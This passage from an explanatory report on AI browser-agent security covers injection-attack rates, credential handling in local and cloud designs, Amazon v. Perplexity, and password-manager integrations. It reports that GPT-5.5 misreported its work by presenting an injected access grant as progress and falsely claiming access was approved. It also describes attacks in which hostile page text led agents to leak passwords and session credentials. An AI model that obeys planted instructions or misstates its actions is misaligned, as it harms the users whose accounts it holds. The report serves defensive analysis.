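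The unprotected rate was higher than in the pilot despite the newer model, probably because the tests were harder. By November 2025 Anthropic was testing the extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. The 2025 and 2026 figures therefore can't be compared exactly, but a fall from 11.2 to 0.5 percent is a large improvement, given that the later attacks were probably stronger.

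Much of that protection comes from software around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes probes that inspect tool results and flag likely injections before the model acts. A separate classifier can block dangerous actions, including those in the browser. A developer who builds an agent on the same model without these safeguards should expect a success rate closer to the unprotected one.

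The Decoder reported that no browser attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, in 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample, it would be compatible with an attack working in up to about 2.3 percent of real situations. Testers wrote the scenarios, so they are not a random sample, and real attackers will look for situations that the testers missed.

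According to the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic generated the browser attacks by testing Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. The attacks still succeed against newer models when those models run without additional safeguards. But a newer model may resist them partly because they were developed against an older one, and Anthropic cautions that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security".

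In two tests of Fable 5.1 on coding tasks, the success rate depended heavily on the choice of attack. On a benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan, which reuses attacks from public competitions, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that had trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade succeeded in 9.26 percent of its attempts without the injection probes and 2.05 percent with them. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, it succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios without the probes and 18 with them.

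Anthropic calls Shade's conditions deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone will notice. This is a fair point about a company's internal agent, but it is weaker for a consumer browser extension, which an attacker can install and practise on in private.

### Comparing companies

Gray Swan's benchmark allows a rough comparison between developers. Its 37 scenarios cover coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen, with no separate category for browser agents. The attacks aim at serious harm, such as stealing private data or making payments. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

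| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Anthropic reports that the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and that most others were between 24 and 53 percent. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection probes. Anthropic believes that Gray Swan tested the public versions of the other companies' models, possibly with extra safeguards. Most of Fable 5.1's failures came in the category closest to browser use, operating a computer through the screen, where the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1 percent.

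Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish in this comparison. The scores also depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. The Decoder earlier reported 2.0 percent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, less than half the later figure. Between the two figures, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results.

OpenAI's published results are harder to compare with these. According to VentureBeat, the safety document for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection only in connectors, which link the model to services such as email, and OpenAI tested only with attacks it already knew. The document did not give a success rate for browsing. In Hossen's browser tests, GPT-5.5 was one of the two models that followed the injected note in every undefended run.

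OpenAI reported few failures for the next version, GPT-5.6, when the attack came directly through the chat. Attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attackers normally reach a browser agent through outside content. OpenAI describes a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found the newer model less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browsing tests. These statements do not include the rate at which attacks still succeed.

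These figures can go out of date within months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card.

### One percent, a hundred times

A low rate can still add up for someone who uses an agent every day. Here an exposure means one occasion on which the agent reads text that contains an attack. If each exposure has probability p of success, and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is

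1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attack independently has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Most web pages contain no attack, so a user might take years to accumulate a hundred exposures. It might take only an afternoon if an attacker fills the user's inbox with malicious messages.

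An agent's real encounters with attacks are not independent. Suppose one attack in a hundred always fools a certain agent and the other 99 never do. If the agent meets a hundred attacks picked at random, it has a 63 percent chance of being fooled at least once. If it instead meets one randomly picked attack a hundred times, the chance is only 1 percent, because that attack will either succeed every time or fail every time.

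VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen without safeguards, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt. The chance of at least one success after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance without safeguards would have reached 98 percent by the 20th attempt. Some situations were apparently much harder to exploit than others, and further attempts at those added little.

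The formula does not account for changes in the rate. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise it over time, and a developer who fixes a weakness can lower it for everyone at once.

The dependence also affects how harm spreads among users. People who use the same product have much the same model and safeguards, so their risks are not independent. If they were, a 1 percent risk would mean about ten hijackings among a thousand users. Anthropic points out that one malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes and, if it works, compromise every agent that summarises it. A low average rate could therefore include long periods with few successful attacks and an occasional attack that works on nearly everyone who receives it.

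### Harm outside the tests

None of the measured attacks took anything from a real victim. Hossen used invented accounts on his own server, and Shapira and colleagues used test accounts when their agents reached Facebook and Twitter. Estimating actual harm would require the success rate as well as the number of pages and messages that contain working attacks, the number of agents that read them, and the accounts those agents are logged in to.

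Criminals have a motive to use Hossen's attack, since they already use a version of it on people. In consent phishing, an attacker registers an app and persuades a signed-in person to approve its request for access. Hossen cites a January 2023 Microsoft investigation into one such campaign. The same attacker could also get a browser agent to approve the request.

A victim can't tell from a site's logs that an agent was misled, so he may depend on the agent's own account of its work, which can also be misleading. In one of Hossen's undefended runs, GPT-5.5 openly told the user that it had approved the access request, but presented this as progress on the task. In two of the runs where the service had blocked the request, the agent wrongly said that access was approved. A user who relied on these summaries would miss the problem in the first case and look for a grant that didn't exist in the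 other two.

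## Does running the agent locally keep credentials off cloud services?

A user's secrets can also leak from the company that runs the agent, even if nobody misleads the model. A thief might break into the company's servers, or a court might order it to hand over what it has stored. Some browser makers say their products avoid this problem because the agent works on the user's device. This is mostly true of passwords and cookies, but the agent usually sends the pages it reads to a model on a server, including any secrets on them.

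### One electricity bill, three designs

Suppose the woman with the webmail account wants an agent to pay her electricity bill with the card the utility already has on file. The agent has to get into her account on the utility's website, read the amount due and press the payment button.

In the first design, the browser runs on her laptop and the model runs on a server. Most of what the agent's software reads therefore goes to the model's provider, but the password and the cookie don't have to, according to *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an analysis by a former Mozilla employee on the technical blog Educated Guesswork. The provider receives the billing page, but the cookie used to open it stays in the browser.

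The second design uses a cloud browser, which runs on the provider's computer too. She has to sign in there separately, and the utility sends the session cookie to that computer instead of her laptop.

The third design runs both the browser and the model on her laptop. Educated Guesswork says Perplexity could do this with Comet, but would have to use a less powerful model. The only outside computer that has to handle the bill would then be the utility's.

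In the table, "device" means her laptop and "provider" means the company behind the agent. In all three designs, the utility also receives the password at sign-in and the cookie with each later request.

| Design | Step | Password | Session cookie | Page content | Model request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local browser, model on a server | Sign in | Device | Device | Device | None, if she signs in herself |
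| Local browser, model on a server | Read the bill and pay | Device, if saved | Device | Device and provider | Device to provider |
| Local browser, model on a server | Afterwards | Device, if saved | Device, until it expires | Provider, for a limited time | Provider, for a limited time |
| Cloud browser | Sign in | Device, then provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Cloud browser | Read the bill and pay | Not stored, according to OpenAI | Provider | Provider | Provider |
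| Cloud browser | Afterwards | Not stored, according to OpenAI | Provider, until it expires or she clears it | Provider, depending on her settings | Provider, depending on her settings |
| Local browser, model on the device | All steps | Device | Device | Device | Device |

The last design, which runs the model on the laptop, exposes the least to the provider but doesn't protect against malicious instructions on a web page. Those instructions reach a local model as easily as one on a server, and the agent has the same logins to misuse. The local model might even be easier to mislead. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, most of the protection came from safeguards around the model, and a company that moved the model to the laptop would have to move those safeguards too.

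The provider also keeps some control over a fully local agent. Educated Guesswork points out that the provider can update the model and its standing instructions remotely, as browser makers already do with the rest of their software.

### What Opera says stays on the device

When Opera announced its Neon browser in May 2025, it contrasted the product with agents that depend on "cloud-based virtual machines with your credentials". Opera said Neon would browse on the user's computer, so browsing history, logins and cookies would stay "private and local".

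Opera is more cautious in *Neon browser AI*, the product's FAQ. It says login credentials, passwords, card details and cookies stay on the device "as much as possible" and never go to its AI engine. These two claims don't fit together well, since the first allows exceptions and the second doesn't. Further down, Opera says more definitely that neither credentials a user enters on a website nor payment details go to its servers.

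Neon Do, the part of the browser that acts on websites, sends page content to Opera's and OpenAI's servers, which according to Opera delete it after 30 days. The launch claim is plausible for cookies, because the model doesn't need them, but wrong for at least part of the browsing history. For example, an electricity bill on OpenAI's server reveals that the user visited the utility's site and how much she owes.

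Opera says Neon avoids screenshots where it can and reads the DOM instead. This may be riskier for passwords, since the DOM holds the characters that a screenshot shows as dots. Opera could reduce the risk by removing the contents of password fields before the page leaves the device, but it doesn't mention doing so. The *Opera Neon* entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, lists no testing by outsiders.

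According to the entry, Neon keeps its agent off high-risk pages such as banking sites and pauses for the user before completing a transaction or downloading a file. The entry also lists a prompt injection flaw reported through Bugcrowd, a platform for security reports.

Opera says its Neon Do agent works in the user's session, including on "pages you're logged into". A misled agent could use those logins even if Opera kept every password and cookie on the device. The AI Agent Index contradicts Opera's description by comparing the agent's environment to a blank Opera browser, which would mean that the agent starts without logins.

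Only part of Neon runs locally. Neon Make, which builds things like web pages and reports, runs mainly in the cloud, and Opera keeps Neon Make's data for six months.

### Secrets that travel with the page

Perplexity describes Comet much as Opera describes Neon. Insurance Journal (2025) reported on November 5 that, according to Perplexity, user credentials stayed on the device and were never on the company's servers. But Comet does send those servers encrypted screenshots or copies of the page's HTML, according to a Perplexity court brief cited by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Perplexity also says in the brief that it deletes the screenshots within 30 days. The encryption protects the page on its way to Perplexity, but the page must be decrypted before the model can read it.

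Two days before the Insurance Journal report, Zenity Labs had told Perplexity about the attack in which Comet sent out a password from a 1Password vault. The model ran on a server and composed the web address that carried the password, so the password had almost certainly reached that server. Perplexity's statement may be accurate for the passwords that Comet saves, but it can't be true of every password that appears on a page.

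Amazon (2025) made a broader accusation in a cease-and-desist letter that October, writing that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, security keys and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. The terms don't show that Perplexity collected passwords, and companies often write such terms more broadly than they need. Still, if Amazon's reading is correct, the contract did not bar Perplexity from collecting users' passwords, so users were relying on how Comet happened to work.

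OpenAI's Atlas browser also ran locally, but it had an optional memory feature that summarised pages on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI evidently expected some pages to contain secrets, because it applied filters designed to keep out bank account numbers, online credentials and account recovery details. Such filters are useful but can't catch everything, because a password can look like any other word and lacks the standard format that lets software recognise card numbers.

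A stored copy of a secret is riskier the longer the secret works. If the utility emails a code to confirm the payment and the agent opens the webmail to find it, the provider receives the code with the rest of the message, but a thief who finds it there a week later can't use it. A recovery code or a developer's API key may work for years, so a provider that keeps pages for 30 days could expose it while it still works.

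### ChatGPT's cloud browser

OpenAI now offers a design in ChatGPT Work that is close to the one Opera criticised in 2025. OpenAI initially avoided handling credentials, telling users in July 2026 that its cloud browser worked only on public pages and that a task would stop if the site required a login or payment. The browser could save cookies but could not use them to sign in.

That changed on August 25, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, which lists the new feature for the Plus and Pro plans. When the agent reaches a supported login page, it pauses and requests a sign-in. A separate model first looks for signs of phishing in the request and in the page that will receive the password. The user can check the address, a preview of the form and the live website before entering a username, a password and, if the site asks for one, a two-factor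 code.

OpenAI says that the username and password go directly to the remote browser, that the model can't see them and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. This keeps the password away from the model, but not away from the provider's computer. The remote browser needs the password to sign in, so it passes through a machine that OpenAI runs, if only briefly. A local browser sends it straight to the utility. (Some password managers can fill in logins for a local agent while hiding them from the model.)

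Once she has signed in, the model can read her bill, her address and anything else the utility displays, just as it could if the browser were on her laptop. This information becomes part of the task, and OpenAI handles it according to the data settings in her ChatGPT account.

The session cookie stays in the remote browser, which uses it for later tasks until the session expires. Notebookcheck considers this a bigger concern than the password, since the cookie is enough to open the account. The user also can't watch over the remote browser as she can her laptop. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* notes that work can continue after she turns off her computer. This is convenient for long tasks, but closing the laptop won't stop a misled cloud agent as it would a local one.

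She can sign the cloud browser out by clearing its cookies on its page in ChatGPT's settings, either for one site or for all of them. This deletes the remote browser's copy of the cookie, but a copy that someone had already taken might keep working until the utility ended the session. If she suspects theft, she should also end the session from the utility's account settings, if the site allows it. Signing out on her laptop may not help, because the laptop has its own session.

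By default, the cloud browser asks before it opens a new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT judge the addresses, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. OpenAI has designed ChatGPT to ask again in the chat before it makes a payment, even on an approved site. Atlas had a similar instruction to ask before sending messages, and Zenity's researchers got past it. Their August demonstrations did not include the cloud browser, so they don't show whether its confirmations are harder to get past.

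### Breaches, court orders and hostile pages

Suppose a woman is signed in to forty sites on her laptop, and a thief copies everything her agent's provider has stored. If the agent uses her local browser, the thief gets the pages it read recently, including any secrets on them, but none of the cookies for those forty sites. If it uses a cloud browser where she has signed in only to her utility account, he may also get a working session for that account. He may get other customers' sessions too, which makes the provider a more attractive target than any single laptop. A court order, likewise, can obtain from the provider only what it has.

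The local agent is riskier, however, when it encounters a hostile page, because the page might send it to any of the forty accounts, while the cloud browser has only one login to misuse. Zenity's takeover of a Slack account, for instance, depended on the victim's open Gmail session. A cloud browser has no Gmail session unless the user logs in to Gmail there.

However, ChatGPT Work can also reach her accounts through connected apps. One of OpenAI's examples is tracking a package with details from a connected email account. An agent with that connection can read the mailbox even though the cloud browser has no cookie for it. OpenAI recommends connected apps over the cloud browser when either would work. A connection can give less access than a full login, but permission to read email may be enough to find a confirmation code.

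A less obvious weakness of local execution is that the provider's servers send the commands that the local browser carries out. Educated Guesswork notes that a provider could skip the model and write the commands itself, and the browser would carry them out with the customer's credentials. The blog doesn't accuse Perplexity of doing this. But an attacker who took control of the servers, instead of just copying data from them, might be able to do the same. The attacker could then act in all forty accounts while the browser was open, without obtaining a cookie, unless the browser itself restricted which commands it would carry out.

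A separate browser on the device, such as the one in OpenAI's desktop app, is probably the best compromise for someone who needs an agent in only one or two accounts. If the woman signs in only to the utility there and doesn't import her other logins, the provider doesn't hold her cookie and a misled agent can't use her other thirty-nine accounts.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Where the browser runs also mattered in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. In August 2025, Amazon complained to Perplexity that Comet's agent was shopping in customers' accounts without identifying itself, although Amazon's conditions of use require it to. Comet presents itself to websites as Google Chrome. Amazon tried to block the agent, sent a cease-and-desist letter in October and sued in November.

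Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent out of Amazon accounts until the case was decided. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

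On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The judges looked at which computers communicated with each other. Comet takes a screenshot on the user's computer and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. The browser then contacts Amazon from the user's computer. Amazon's own expert had conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com", according to PPC Land. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon with the agent's help. The agent can't be the one accessing Amazon because the law refers to access by a person and the agent is a tool, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

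Cooley contrasts this with the earlier *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where the defendant's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. They found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

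Amazon argued that Perplexity was steering the agent through its customers' computers. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that Amazon compared Perplexity's defence to that of an arsonist who sends a mail bomb and blames the postman. At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer added that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the user could not be the only one accessing Amazon.

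Educated Guesswork replies that the shopping stops only because Perplexity chose to run the model on its own servers. If the model ran on the user's laptop, the shopping would continue, and Amazon would probably object just as much. This is a good answer to the lawyer's test, but it doesn't prove that the user is in control. The blog supports users' right to choose their own software, but it also says that traffic from a user's computer isn't proof that the user is directing it. For example, when Atlas ordered a tablet for Zenity's researchers, the instructions came from a stranger. The Ninth Circuit considered an agent carrying out its user's instructions, so its ruling doesn't settle who is responsible for an order like that.

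EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the case, says the ruling is right both legally and technically. The ruling is narrow, because the judges assessed only Amazon's chances under two anti-hacking laws and left open claims based on contracts or torts (civil wrongs such as trespass). They also left room for a different result if an agent acted more independently or if the company's servers contacted the website directly.

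A cloud browser contacts the website directly from a computer that the provider runs, so the ruling gives OpenAI less protection for its cloud browser than it gives Perplexity for Comet. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. Companies now have a legal reason to run agents on the user's device, but doing so wouldn't protect a customer whose agent had been misled.

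Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents that enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case went back to the district court.

On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. This is only an allegation, but the ruling depended on one account of how Comet works, so evidence against that account could matter later. The case was still open in late November, according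 to Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026).

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before it filed the complaint. Amazon objected in part that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because whatever a user shares goes into secure storage where the agent can use it without seeing it. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Meta can store a password without showing it to the agent.

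## Can an agent sign in without seeing the password?

An agent can sign in to a website without receiving the password if separate software stores the password and enters it when the model requests a login. The software sends back only whether the sign-in worked. Meta says Muse works this way, and ChatGPT's cloud browser does something similar with a form that the user fills in by hand. A password manager can save the user that typing, since it already holds the logins and checks a page's address before filling one in.

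This design tries to stop the agent from reading a password or sending it elsewhere, while still letting it use the login. In the attack on Comet, the agent could send out a 1Password login because it was operating the vault's own website, whereas an agent that can only ask for a login doesn't have the password.

### From the request to the signed-in page

1Password launched a product of this kind, 1Password for Claude, on July 16, 2026 (Cohen and Culea, 2026, *1Password for Claude*). It is in beta for paying Claude customers on Macs, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*. The user needs both companies' desktop apps and browser extensions.

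Suppose the woman with the webmail account asks Claude to pay her electricity bill, but the utility's website has signed her out. Before Claude can request the login, its desktop app has to pair with the 1Password desktop app. 1Password uses code signing, which lets the operating system check who published a program, to confirm that the Claude app comes from Anthropic. It rejects pairing requests from any program that isn't on its list of partners. The woman confirms the pairing once, for one 1Password account.

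Claude's app gives 1Password an identifier for each agent session, and 1Password creates cryptographic keys tied to that identifier. Every later request must include proof that the sender holds those keys, and one session can't access logins that the user approved for another. 1Password's design assumes that any extension in the browser might try to contact 1Password's extension. The design of Claude's extension was less cautious, because it trusted messages on the basis that they came from claude.ai.

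At the utility's login page, Claude sends 1Password the name of the site it needs to sign in to and can add a short reason. 1Password treats both as unverified. It uses them to search for matching logins and displays them as plain text, so the text can't imitate 1Password's buttons. The woman sees the request in the 1Password desktop app, with the matching login already selected. She can approve it with her fingerprint, choose a different login or refuse. Because this prompt is outside the browser, a hostile extension can't click it the way LayerX's test extension clicked Claude's own confirmations.

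After she approves, the desktop app sends the login to the 1Password extension in her browser. The two programs encrypt it in transit, so the relay that carries it across the Mac can't read or alter it. The password doesn't pass through Anthropic's servers or 1Password's. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory, without writing it to disk, and deletes it when Claude reports the task complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. That limit is slightly longer than the vault could stay unlocked in the Comet attack, but Claude can use only the logins the woman has approved, while Comet could open anything in the unlocked vault.

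The extension fills in a login only on a page that matches a website saved with it. The match is fairly loose by default. For example, 1Password says it can suggest a login saved for one subdomain on the site's other subdomains. A neglected subdomain might therefore count as the genuine site, and the ShadowPrompt attack on Claude's extension started from such a subdomain. If no login matches, 1Password advises the user to check the saved address and update it. Users should be careful about updating it, because a fake page would also produce no suggestion.

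The password has to be in the page briefly for the site to receive it. Claude stops reading and tracking the page while 1Password fills in the login, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If the submission failed, 1Password clears every field it filled before Claude resumes reading. Otherwise the password could remain in the DOM, where Claude in Chrome was able to read a masked password in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests.

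Claude receives only the name of the approved item, the username and websites saved with it, and reports of success or failure.

1Password also hides its own buttons and suggestions in any tab that Claude controls, so the agent can't click them to get a login the user hasn't approved. 1Password calls this state Agentic Mode. It is on by default, even for people who have never connected Claude to 1Password, and Cohen and Culea write that it supports some other agents too. But the user can't use the extension to fill in logins on other sites until she closes Claude's tabs.

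### What 1Password leaves to others

1Password lists several risks that it accepts. One is that an attacker who can already run programs on the Mac with the user's permissions can interfere with the protections. Another is a fault in Claude's desktop app, which 1Password trusts to describe its sessions accurately once the two apps have paired. Someone who took over that app could send false requests, although the user would still have to approve each one. The pause during filling presumably depends on Anthropic's software too, since it has to stop reading the page.

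1Password also can't protect a password after the browser sends the form to the website. Any script running in the login page may be able to read what 1Password fills in, just as it could if the user typed it. A person using a password manager by hand faces much the same risks, so accepting them seems reasonable. 1Password also doesn't control what the agent does once it is signed in. This last risk on the list is larger than the others and specific to agents.

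The system doesn't support passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key, and it may not work on sites where people sign in through Google or a similar service. Where the system doesn't work, users have to sign in themselves.

All this is the two companies' own description of their design, and neither mentions an outside test of it.

In October, 1Password (2026) announced a broader version, 1Password for Agents. Its partners include Meta (for Muse), OpenAI (for ChatGPT Work), and Perplexity, whose Comet browser had sent out the vault login a year earlier. Each agent identifies itself with its own digital key, and the user approves requests on her own device. Some of these integrations are not available yet, and customers can join a waitlist.

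The protection may be weaker when the agent runs in a cloud browser, because the password has to pass through the provider's computer, as it does with ChatGPT's sign-in form.

### Gemini and Google Password Manager

Google makes the browser, the password manager and the agent, so it doesn't need to integrate with another company's product. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Gemini requests the user's permission before Chrome signs in with a saved password, and that the model has "no direct access" to the password store, meaning that Chrome fills in the password.

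A user's permission appears to last longer with Gemini in Chrome than in 1Password's design. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users where to find the list of sites that Gemini may sign in to automatically, and how to remove one. A woman who let Gemini sign in to her utility account in the spring may have forgotten about it by December. 1Password asks again in each new session, which gives users more chances to notice an odd request but also more prompts to approve out of habit.

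A model without access to the password store may still be able to read a password in the page. Google doesn't describe a pause like the one in 1Password for Claude. Chrome with Gemini did not reveal a masked password in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it never would.

Many tasks don't involve the password manager, because the agent can use sites where the user is already signed in. Google warns that Gemini can do this on any such site. Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, can also work in a remote browser, for instance after the user closes her laptop. That browser doesn't have the user's existing logins, so when a site requires one, Spark stops until the user takes over.

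### A name in place of the secret

Developers who build their own browser agents often give the real password only to the software around the model, and give the model a placeholder name for it. To type the password, the model writes the placeholder, and the software replaces it with the real value. Stagehand, a toolkit for building such agents, does this just before the browser acts. Stagehand's *Act*, a guide to one of its commands, recommends placeholders for passwords and API keys because the model's provider never receives the real values.

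Hiding a password from the model doesn't protect it if the software will type it into any website. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) describes an attack on an early version of Browser Use, the open-source agent that Shapira and colleagues and Hossen also tested. The attack used text on a web page to direct the agent to submit its placeholders to the attacker's website. Because the software replaced placeholders in the model's output with the real values, the model could give away a username and password it had never seen.

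Browser Use had a setting that restricted the agent to a list of approved websites, but the check handled some addresses incorrectly and could let the agent visit sites that weren't on the list. The researchers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the developers fixed it in version 0.1.45.

The current version of Browser Use no longer accepts the old placeholders. Instead, the model calls a function that types a named secret, and a developer can restrict each secret to particular websites. Before typing, the software checks the browser-reported address of the frame that will receive the keystrokes, and it types nothing if it can't establish that address. Browser Use notes that in its cloud service, permission for a shop doesn't extend to a payment company's form inside the shop's page, so the developer has to add the payment company separately.

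Browser Use also removes secrets, including reversed and encoded copies, from the text that goes back to the model. For one-time codes, it stores the seed that generates them and types only the current six-digit code.

Browser Use's documentation warns developers that "This is not a sandbox". Code that the model writes runs in the same process that holds the secrets, so it can read them. Screenshots go to the model unaltered, which exposes a secret in any field that doesn't mask it. Browser Use recommends running untrusted tasks in a container or virtual machine, which separates them from the rest of the computer. Developers can also start the agent in a browser profile that is already signed in. Nobody then has to type the password, but the agent has the session from the start.

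| Design | What the model receives | Who permits the login | How long the permission lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | Item name, username, websites, result | The user, in the 1Password app | Until the session ends, or nine hours at most |
| Gemini with Google Password Manager | No stored passwords | The user, for each site | Apparently until she removes the site |
| Browser Use's cloud service | The secret's name | The developer, in advance | One run |

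### When an AI model keeps the passwords

A developer could also put one AI agent in charge of the passwords and have the others ask it to sign in. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) tested this with a team of agents in which only the Credential Manager agent could use the user's saved logins. They compared the team with a single agent that had all the same tools.

The user's task was to answer an email and visit a product link in it. The link led to ebuy.shop, where the researchers had put up a fake Amazon login page. The browser held a saved login for the real Amazon. The team's shopping agent saw the words "Amazon Sign In" and asked the Credential Manager for the Amazon login, which the Credential Manager typed into the page.

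In 241 of 288 runs, the researchers' server received both the username and the password. The table gives the share of runs that ended this way, and each figure is based on 36 runs.

| Model | Single agent | Team with a Credential Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% |

Three of the models failed almost every time, whether they worked alone or as a team of agents. GPT-5.4 usually resisted alone but usually failed as a team. Malla and Siby think the warning signs disappeared as one agent summarised the task for the next. The request that reached the Credential Manager came from a trusted agent and no longer mentioned a link in a stranger's email.

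The agents almost never warned the user. In five runs, the agent mentioned in its final answer that the page did not match its address, but in three of those it leaked the login anyway. Some agents looked for a login for ebuy.shop, found none, and then submitted the one for Amazon.

The researchers also tried stricter written instructions, which told the Credential Manager to check the full context before filling in a login and to distrust text on the page. The leak rate fell from 100 to 75 percent for the GPT-5.2 team and from 92 to 58 percent for the GPT-5.4 team, but hardly changed for the Claude models. With 12 runs in each condition, the GPT-5.4 team's drop is from 11 leaks to 7, so chance may explain some of it. Having the agents write out a plan before acting did not reliably help either, and GPT-5.4 on its own went from no leaks to leaking in 33 percent of runs.

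The instructions did not explicitly say that the page's address had to match the saved website, and a more exact rule might have worked better. All four models now have successors. But the experiment gives little reason to think a secret is safe merely because a separate agent holds it. Malla and Siby call for controls that don't depend on a model's judgement.

### A rule and a barrier

The Credential Manager had instructions to be careful, whereas 1Password's extension compares the page's address with the one in the saved login. If the page is on ebuy.shop and the saved login is for amazon.com, the extension doesn't fill anything in, even if the page looks convincing or another agent asks it to. Arguments that can persuade a person or a model to accept a strange address don't affect this comparison.

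Anthropic uses two approaches. It prohibits Claude in Chrome from entering sensitive data, a rule the model has to recognise and follow each time. With 1Password for Claude, the model doesn't receive the password, so it can't break the rule by entering it. Hossen's two defences against unwanted access grants differed in the same way.

A barrier can still have faults, as when an early version of Browser Use misread addresses, but an update can fix them. Its coverage is also limited by design. The address check, for example, controls which site receives the password but not what happens afterward.

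### After the sign-in

Hiding the password doesn't restrict what the agent does with the session after it signs in. 1Password says its guarantees do not extend to "the agent's behavior once a session exists". If Claude signs in to the utility's website through 1Password and then reads a hostile message there, Claude can do anything the site lets the woman do without entering her password again.

1Password also hides only the one-time codes it generates. An agent that opens the mailbox can still read emailed codes, which Zenity Labs' attack through Gmail relied on.

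A misled agent may give away the session itself. In another of Malla and Siby's experiments, the user asked the agent to buy a product and to look online for a fix if anything went wrong. The checkout failed, and a forum post planted by the researchers recommended uploading the shop's session data to a "validation" site. Over 72 runs per model, the share of runs in which the agent uploaded live session credentials ranged from 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

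The test shop supplied the session data as a file, to stand in for an agent reading its own cookies. The result therefore shows how readily the agents gave away session data they could reach. On a real site, agents often couldn't read an HttpOnly cookie. Stricter instructions worked better here than against the fake login page. They stopped the leaks for Sonnet 4.6, both alone and in a team, but not for the teams running on the other three models. A password manager could not have prevented any of these leaks, because a site issues the session token only after the password manager has finished.

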